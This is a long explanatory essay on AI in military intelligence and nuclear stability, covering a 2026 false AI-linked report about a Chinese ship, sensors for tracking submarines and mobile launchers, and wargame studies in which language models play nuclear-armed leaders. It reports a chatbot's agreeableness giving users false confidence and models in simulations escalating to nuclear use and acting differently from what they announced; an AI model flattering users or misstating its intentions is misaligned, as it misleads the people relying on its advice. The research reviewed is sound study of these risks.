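The summary of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst. That is partly fair, because the analyst sent the report and was responsible for its contents. It is harder to judge whether the analyst was careless, because nobody has published the question, the chatbot's reply or any warning that came with it.

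Research on language models suggests how a trained person could accept such an answer. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. If an analyst suspected the ship and asked whether its cargo could be for nuclear weapons, the model might therefore have reinforced the suspicion. Neither study shows that this happened here.

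Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts are especially likely to trust these tools, though this is officials' impression rather than a measurement. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, automation bias varied with how much people knew about AI, which may matter more than their age.

Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the first error. In a standard report, a chatbot's answer looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Officials discovered the role of AI only when they looked closely. A label would have helped, but a better safeguard would have been to link each claim to the original intercept or manifest entry, as engineers do when they record the pedigree of sensor data. A reader could then have asked which document mentioned nuclear parts.

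The way the government used AI had made such errors more likely. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials told CNN different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* adds that some experienced officials, including supporters of military AI, think the technology has pressured analysts to issue intelligence faster. One source said similar false outputs had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

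In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the adoption of AI and put leading models in the hands of 3 million military and civilian staff, at every level of secrecy. The officials who favour this argue that the United States cannot afford to make decisions more slowly than China in a future war. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most were probably routine. But even if one prompt in a million led to a false report that reached commanders, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports. (That error rate is invented.)

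### The check that worked

A person stopped the operation by rechecking the underlying information. No account explains who asked for the review or why. If the rules require one before every boarding, the military had a working safeguard, although it came very late. If the review happened only because one officer was curious, the outcome depended on luck, and the next false report is much less likely to be caught. The Pentagon could say which it was without revealing much about its sources.

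The slowness of ships also helped. In 1979 and 1980 the warning officers had minutes to find out whether missiles were on their way. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, and a navy that spends a few more hours checking its evidence can usually still find the ship. The chatbot may have saved the analyst an afternoon, but the decision whether to board was not as urgent as the missile warnings.

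### How close it came to war

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", though that is a single person's judgement. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a significant diplomatic incident as the likely result had the boarding gone ahead, and a wider conflict as possible in the wrong circumstances.

Past errors of this kind between the two countries support the milder forecast. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, an error that Washington blamed on outdated maps. Both episodes caused great anger in China, but neither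 led to fighting. In 2026, however, American forces were already at war in the region and were preparing an armed boarding without China's agreement. A crew that resisted, or a Chinese warship nearby, could have turned a search into an exchange of fire.

An intelligence service can also make this sort of mistake without a chatbot. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that many social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings. They cited the false intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion and the bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. The criticism is partly fair, since people accepted the chatbot's answer at every step until the last. But AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," as one of CNN's sources said. Without the chatbot, an analyst would have had to find a document that connected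 the ship to nuclear weapons, and might have given up when there wasn't one.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Campbell (2026) also asked the Defense Department for comment for *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, but no reply was published. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have released an official account since, and nobody has named the ship. The Chinese reaction came mainly from analysts. Shen Yi of Fudan University said in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and could create them without sharing algorithms or military models. Days later the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. Washington could use such a channel to ask Beijing what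 a suspicious ship was carrying, but would still have to believe the answer. In 1993 the United States insisted on a search of the Yinhe even though China denied the accusation against the ship.

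## The search for missile submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers are designed to be hard to find, and for most nuclear-armed states they are the core of the second-strike capability. Software that could locate all of them at once would threaten that capability. Most of the relevant software performs a single task, such as picking a faint sound out of noise, labeling vehicles in radar images or predicting where a lost contact has gone.

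### Why retaliation depends on hiding

All nuclear powers recognise that they need forces able to strike back after an attack, according to *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022). In the Belfer Center brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press list three ways to keep such forces safe: protect them with concrete, hide them, or have many of them.

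Concrete silos protected missiles from attack while the warheads aimed at them were inaccurate. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and Lieber and Press put the current figure at about 90%. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War. Both changes make states more dependent on hiding their weapons.

Britain relies entirely on submarines to carry its nuclear weapons. Russia and China also have road-mobile launchers, large trucks that each carry a missile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the United States has none because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its roads.

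### Listening for a submarine

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's propeller and machinery without revealing the searcher, but a single array gives only the direction of a sound, so the navy needs several bearings to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance directly. However, the pulse alerts the submarine's crew, and coatings on the hull absorb part of it. Seabed arrays are lines of underwater microphones, usually connected to the shore by cable. They can operate for years and are most useful at narrow passages that submarines must pass through.

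Using these methods, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War, according to the Belfer Center brief. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Submarines have since become so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another, and commercial shipping has made the oceans louder.

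Listening for longer can reveal a faint sound. Suppose a submarine's pump adds 0.2 units to a sonar reading, while random noise has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could detect the pump in a single reading. But the average of 400 readings has a standard deviation of only 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05, so the pump now stands out by four standard deviations. At one reading a second, this takes less than seven minutes. If the submarine's engineers cut the pump's signal to a tenth, the navy needs 100 times as many readings, or about 11 hours of listening, and by then the submarine has probably moved out of range. (These numbers are illustrative and assume that the noise in each reading is independent.)

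This averaging is decades old. Machine learning can model the background noise better, so that the software can subtract the sounds of passing freighters, rain and whales. It can also recognise patterns spread over many frequencies and microphones without a programmer describing them first. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to assemble ocean data and train software that would outperform people at tracking. Better noise models and pattern recognition don't help if the sound has faded below what the microphones can record. A navy may also have few recordings of a rival's newest submarines to train the software on.

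### Magnetic fields, wakes and drones

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times farther away. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that conventional sensors can detect a submarine whose magnetic field is well suppressed at a few hundred metres. A superconducting sensor might detect it at a few kilometres, and one at the theoretical limit at perhaps 10 kilometres. To do this, engineers would have to filter out natural variations in the field that are much larger than the signal.

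Radar satellites might detect the surface waves made by a submarine moving fast at shallow depth. These waves are 10 to 20 centimetres high, and a satellite can detect them only in a detailed mode that requires its operators to know where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

The hope is that AI could combine all of these clues with intercepted signals and reports from underwater drones. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent, as with the ship in the strait. But a method that can't detect a submarine at patrol speed and depth doesn't contribute any evidence. Fetter and Sankaran note that an underwater drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

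Countermeasures are also fairly simple. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near their own coasts, where their forces can protect the submarines and interfere with foreign sensors.

### How quickly a contact goes stale

Suppose a sensor detects a submarine and then loses it. At 5 knots, the submarine could be up to 50 nautical miles away after 10 hours, in any direction. The search area is

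π × 50² ≈ 7,850 square nautical miles,

which is slightly larger than Sicily. After one hour it would have been only 79 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time, so sightings ten times as frequent make it a hundred times smaller.

Fetter and Sankaran consider a hypothetical magnetic sensor with a range of 5 km, a great improvement on present ones. Covering the area a submarine could reach in one hour would take at least four of these sensors, and covering the area it could reach in 10 hours would take at least 343. Covering the nearly 300 million square kilometres in which American submarines can patrol within range of Russia would take almost 4 million. Searching the whole ocean is therefore close to hopeless, but following a submarine from a port or a strait is much less so. Fetter and Sankaran think such sensors could be useful at a chokepoint like the Luzon Strait,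 between Taiwan and the Philippines.

A mobile launcher is faster but has to use roads. Suppose it can move 30 km from its last known position each hour, and each square kilometre of the country contains 0.2 km of road strong enough to carry it. Both figures are invented. Real roads bend, so the true search area would be smaller.

| Time since last sighting | Submarine at 5 knots | Launcher at 30 km/h | Usable road to search |
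|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 sq nautical miles | 79 sq km | 16 km |
| 48 minutes | 50 sq nautical miles | 1,810 sq km | 362 km |
| 4 hours | 1,260 sq nautical miles | 45,200 sq km | 9,050 km |
| 10 hours | 7,850 sq nautical miles | 283,000 sq km | 56,500 km |

The middle rows match real satellites. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a place about every four hours, and it plans to shorten this interval to as little as 48 minutes. That would cut the search area by a factor of 25. With one heavy lorry on every 5 km of road, the number of vehicles to check would fall from 1,810 to 72.

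Even an exact sighting of a mobile launcher goes out of date while a weapon is on its way. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then the launcher could be anywhere within an area of 700 square kilometres. An attacker needs either weapons much closer to the target or a way to keep tracking it and correct the weapon's aim in flight.

### Searching the roads from space

SkySat's cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran say occur together over land about 30% of the time. Using a year of hourly weather data, they found that two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States were all visible at once less than 1% of the time.

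Radar works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can image the ground in detail or detect moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The system could have imaged a given area only 20% to 40% of the time.

Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much area as one of the large satellites. Matching the total area surveyed by the 2007 system would therefore take about 2,100 small satellites, costing $10 billion to $21 billion before launch. That is cheaper than the large system, but not by the factor of hundreds that the price of a single satellite suggests.

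In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated how radar satellites might track mobile launchers well enough to attack them. He found that this would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. His cost estimate may look high now, but lower satellite prices would not overcome the countermeasures.

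Satellites can also locate launchers by their radio signals. To counter this, crews can use land lines, laser links or very short transmissions. They can also set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, and generative AI could make the decoys' false messages harder to recognise.

The best way to hide a launcher may be to make it look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like a common articulated lorry. In satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. If there are a million other vehicles for each launcher, software that mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a launcher produces about 100 false targets for each real one.

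Real software has made much larger errors. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its output indicated a 90% success rate. A rival will probably keep its best decoys and disguises hidden until a war, when the attacker would have no time to retrain its software to deal with them.

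Mobile launchers are much easier to find when they are in garrison. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs there in peacetime, so they would be vulnerable to a surprise attack even if the attacker couldn't track them. The hours before dispersal are particularly dangerous because satellite images of crews preparing to leave may give a worried rival a reason to strike while it still can.

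### Destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker finds 100 launchers and has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

To have a 90% chance of destroying all the launchers, the attacker would need to succeed against each one 99.9% of the time. But against a state with only ten launchers, a 95% success rate would give a 60% chance of destroying them all.

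Sending two weapons at each launcher would raise the probability of destroying all 100 from 0.6% to 78% only if the second weapon also had an independent 95% chance of success. But an attack on a mobile launcher often fails because the launcher is not where the attacker thinks it is, in which case the second weapon hits the same empty spot.

Shared causes like this can make strikes on different launchers succeed or fail together. An attacker who steals the launchers' movement schedule might find all of them, while a disguise that fools the tracking software once might fool it everywhere. The table compares three cases that each average five surviving launchers. In the middle row, there is a 90% chance that the tracking works well, in which case the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. There is a 10% chance that a countermeasure lowers that 99% to 59%.

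| How outcomes are related | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that 30 or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| Partly shared | 33% | 10% |
| Entirely shared | 95% | 5% |

A shared breakthrough therefore makes a perfect strike far more likely than a calculation that assumes independence would show, and a shared failure can leave dozens of missiles ready to fire back. The attacker may not know which case applies, because a program can give the same confidence level whether or not it has been fooled. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

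The attacker also has to disable submarines and silos at the same time. Winter-Levy said a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could make the rest of the attack pointless.

### The dispute over survivability

In 2017 the debate was mainly about better sensors and weapons in general. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to protect their arsenals from counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own.

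Lieber and Press have stronger evidence for silos than for hidden forces. A silo's location is known, so anyone who knows the attacking missile's accuracy and the silo's hardness can calculate the chance of destroying it. For mobile launchers and submarines, they mainly show that sensors are improving, and they accept in their brief that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge.

Fetter and Sankaran accept that sensors are improving but conclude that a technologically capable rival can offset the danger. Much of the disagreement is about how much the improvement matters. Hiding can become steadily harder, as Lieber and Press argue, and still be easy enough that an attacker can't destroy the whole force. How much the improvement matters also depends on the country. North Korea has fewer launchers and less room to hide them than Russia, and Lieber and Press themselves expect the most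 powerful states to keep their forces secure.

The recent debate is more about how fast AI might improve. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because physical limits remain and rivals would respond to each new method of detection. They are less sure it would survive if AI advanced too quickly for rivals to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives that possibility more weight and argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack feasible.

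Pimpale's case includes missile defence because an attacker might tolerate a few surviving launchers if it could shoot down their missiles. He says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, and calls this grossly inadequate, but he thinks AI could make thousands of them affordable. If each of the five surviving launchers in the example fires a missile with one warhead, the attacker can send eight interceptors at each warhead and has a 99% chance of stopping all five. If each missile carries four warheads, there are 20 to stop with two interceptors apiece, and the chance falls to about 1%. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently and that there are no decoys, both of which favour the defence.

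Pimpale's scenario is possible, but it requires the leading state to find the hidden forces and build the weapons and defences, all before its rival can add decoys or warheads. Software may improve in months, but the state would still have to manufacture satellites and interceptors. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to build AI with general human-level abilities could completely dominate the losers. They also warn that the race would make nuclear relations less stable.

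### Fear without a breakthrough

An attacker needs to be almost certain that it can destroy its rival's entire nuclear force, but a defender may act on much less certainty. A government might find even a 10% chance that a rival has found its submarines intolerable, although the rival would be reckless to attack on those odds. This difference explains Geist and Lohn's point that tracking software can do harm merely by seeming capable.

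The government might send its launchers out of their garrisons. This makes them harder to destroy, but the rival may read the move as preparation for an attack. The government might instead allow local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, which increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Or it might adopt a launch-on-warning policy, which makes the decision depend on sensors that have raised false alarms before.

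The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system partly for this reason. Accounts differ, but most say it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how fear of a first strike that destroys a country's command system can make automated retaliation attractive, and quotes two American authors who proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based version of Perimeter.

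*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they are confident they can retaliate. It also warns of periods when people believe a new technology works better than it does. Overestimating a tracking system could be dangerous because its owner might take more risks and a rival might rush to protect forces that were never in danger.

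China seems to fear a disarming strike even as its arsenal grows. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Chinese writings and weapons programmes still show a desire for more survivable forces, although China is building about 350 new silos. The new silos have not removed this fear because they protect missiles poorly against such a strike.

Entanglement could make this worse in a conventional war. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy Chinese regional missiles, some of which can carry nuclear warheads, and Beijing might see the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it. American conventional weapons face a similar threat, and Wermeling (2026) writes in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that it is uncertain whether the US Army and Marine Corps' new mobile missile launchers could survive against China.

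### Plans to stop missiles before launch

American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for ways to stop a missile before it takes off, such as cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the army and navy, who wanted cheaper alternatives to interceptors. About five years later, a review by the first Trump administration made attacks on missile forces part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

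The Pentagon has also funded research on software that searches for signs of launch preparations. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report about a secret programme to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was about to fire a nuclear missile, and to help track and target the missile. Such software may detect that a launcher has left its shelter, but satellite images can't show whether the crew is training or preparing to fire.

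Rhombus Power, which advertised its forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. According to The New Republic, its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were correct. That percentage means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. If North Korea launched missiles on 30 days of the year, someone who predicted "no launch" every day would be right 92% of the time without ever warning of a launch.

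Rhombus officials say the software can also calm a crisis. They told Politico that it helped de-escalate fighting between India and Pakistan by showing that some activity at Pakistani bases, which might have looked like nuclear preparations, was something else. Such reassurance would be valuable if accurate, but the claim comes from the company that sells the software.

Plans to destroy missiles before launch weaken crisis stability even if nobody carries them out, because they give the other side a reason to fire earlier. Cyberattacks add uncertainty because an attacker can rarely test them on the real system in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran therefore doubt that cyberattacks would tempt a state to start a nuclear war, though a state that had already decided to attack might use them to improve its chances. A state that found an intruder in its systems might also conclude that an attack was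 coming, even if the intruder was only collecting intelligence.

### Companies that track warships and bombers

During the 2026 Iran war, private Chinese firms published what they said were the movements of American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes two of these firms, both based in Hangzhou. One, MizarVision, uses AI to analyse satellite images and the position signals of ships and aircraft. Images credited to it showed two American aircraft carriers in transit and the number of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision holds a certificate that firms need to supply China's armed forces.

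Jing'an Technology released what it said was a recording of two American B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other during the first strikes on Iran, and wrote that "in the eyes of AI" no aircraft was completely stealthy. It later deleted the recording. American officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese firms could intercept the bombers' communications. Even a genuine recording would not show that the firm could follow the bombers or guide a missile to them.

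MizarVision's claims are more believable because much of the work can be done with commercial data. But it does not disclose its sources, and a person familiar with the company said it had no real-time access to American satellite images. Finding a carrier more than 300 metres long, or counting aircraft parked at a known base, is much easier than finding a launcher under a bridge. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that such publicity might be a way to deal with pressure on Chinese intelligence after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president caught it off guard.

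The tracking still matters to nuclear deterrence because B-2s can carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons. A company that learns their routines in a conventional war also learns about part of the American nuclear force. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about adversaries giving Iran intelligence, he said that American forces "move things around" in response. In a nuclear crisis, moving bombers to other airfields would protect them, but Beijing or Moscow might take it as a sign that the bombers were about to attack.

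## Simulated crises: what language models and human players chose

Researchers simulate crises to study questions they cannot safely test in a real one, such as whether Beijing would mistake dispersing bombers for the start of an attack. In some simulations language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and in others people make the choices. The language-model results have led to alarming headlines, partly because reporters treated nuclear threats, limited nuclear strikes and all-out nuclear war as the same thing.

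### The first experiments, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Elbaum and Panter later reused its design and describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals, interacted for 14 simulated days. A single language model played all eight, choosing each country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran each simulation ten times.

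Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early on, with jumps that followed no predictable pattern, and none de-escalated over the 14 days. They also tended to start arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The average scores can mislead, because it takes 30 offers of peace talks to cancel out one nuclear attack.

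GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five models trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. This suggests that RLHF made the other models more restrained, but one model without RLHF is weak evidence.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts by giving both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not adapt properly to different kinds of opponent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models "can be more aggressive". The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models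 are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

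In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical value.

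The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also gave any nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three rungs up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

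Payne distinguishes several levels of nuclear escalation. Signalling includes alerts, test explosions and threats against the enemy's forces. Tactical use begins with a single strike on a military target. Threats to destroy cities rank higher, and all-out nuclear war ranks highest. The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model has 14 results, because a game it plays against itself counts twice.

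| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (one case) | 14% (two cases, both accidents) |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 20 of the 21 games, which is the 95% figure that made the news. But this category seems to include every rung of the ladder above the first nuclear strike, and two of those rungs are only threats. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used tactical nuclear weapons even if it had fired none. The share of games with a nuclear strike could therefore be lower than 95%.

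The percentage is also a share of games, not moves. The models made about 650 moves, and Payne counted 28 at the tactical level or higher. That count leaves out final turns, which could add at most 42, so between 4% and 11% of all moves reached that level. For comparison, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

All-out war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it once. That was Gemini, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it, which may have added to the confusion.)

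AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that called AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". The commentary accepts the headline as accurate and says the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. But Payne's study had no human players, so it could not support the comparison. The 95% also includes games that never went beyond limited strikes or threats.

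### Deadlines, threats and concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level every time in those games and won six of the eight. In games without a deadline, it reached that level in one of six results and lost all four games against other models. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different storylines, with higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects.

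Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He can't confirm this, because OpenAI has not published the details of the model's training. Whatever the cause, a tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level moves. The models' announcements did not reliably predict their moves. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70% of its moves in the middle of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly.

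### Did the rules cause the escalation?

The scoring helps explain why, because a side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and the score did not include dead civilians or ruined cities. The scoring in the COA-GPT test had the same weakness.

Another of Payne's rules made the first nuclear strike more valuable. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a threat against military forces until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, after which it counted in full. Payne intended this to reflect the idea that such threats are hard to believe before anyone has used one. The models did not know the values, but they could see the territory shift after each turn.

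The roles may also have encouraged escalation. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and very tolerant of risk. Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", justified several moves by citing that reputation. Payne responds that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is a good reason to believe the models differ, but it doesn't show how much any of them would have escalated if the instructions had described calmer leaders.

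Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). The models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely. They avoided war, even when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms.

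League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's by letting players choose their own goals and by not giving them a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' training text, which covers coercion and nuclear strategy far more than de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly right, since an order to win might bring out habits that a model learned from Cold War strategists. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario could separate the causes.

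Limited nuclear use also seems more common than all-out war in other simulations. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues tested models without a game. In their benchmark, which CSIS and Scale AI published in August 2026, a model advises a state on one decision at a time. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model picks one of five answers: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state that received the advice and sometimes added sentences about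 a threat to its survival. They gave every version to eight models five times each, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers on escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9%, although it also chose "no escalation" more than any other model. Threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model.

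These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from counting single decisions instead of whole games. Suppose two players each have a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn. A game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's study, involves 32 decisions, so the chance of at least one nuclear strike is

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

A small risk per decision can therefore add up to a large risk per crisis. The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, but in a real crisis later decisions would probably be more dangerous. The calculated risk is still well below 95%, so Payne's rules, scenarios or choice of models must account for the rest.

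The models' advice depended on which state they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. These differences aren't necessarily a flaw, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely, a quarter mentioned its no-first-use policy. An older study that Elbaum and Panter describe, also led by Jensen, found models most aggressive in the roles of the United States and Britain. It tested earlier models and measured escalation in general, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to treat either as a lasting fact about language models.

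The models' answers also varied between runs. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions for which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

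The fixed answers were a limitation. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, typically proposing a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. No human experts answered the questions, so researchers can use the benchmark to compare models with one another but not with the advisers they might assist.

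### Reducing escalation with a few words

Elbaum and Panter thought the early experiments had tested models carelessly. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They used only the scenario that starts without a crisis and ran each version ten times.

First they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Then they returned the temperature to 1 and tried three additions to the instructions, each of about 50 words or fewer. One summarised research on how escalation happens. The other two told the model to write out its private thoughts before acting, one on how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking an adversary and the other specifically on how to de-escalate.

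| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
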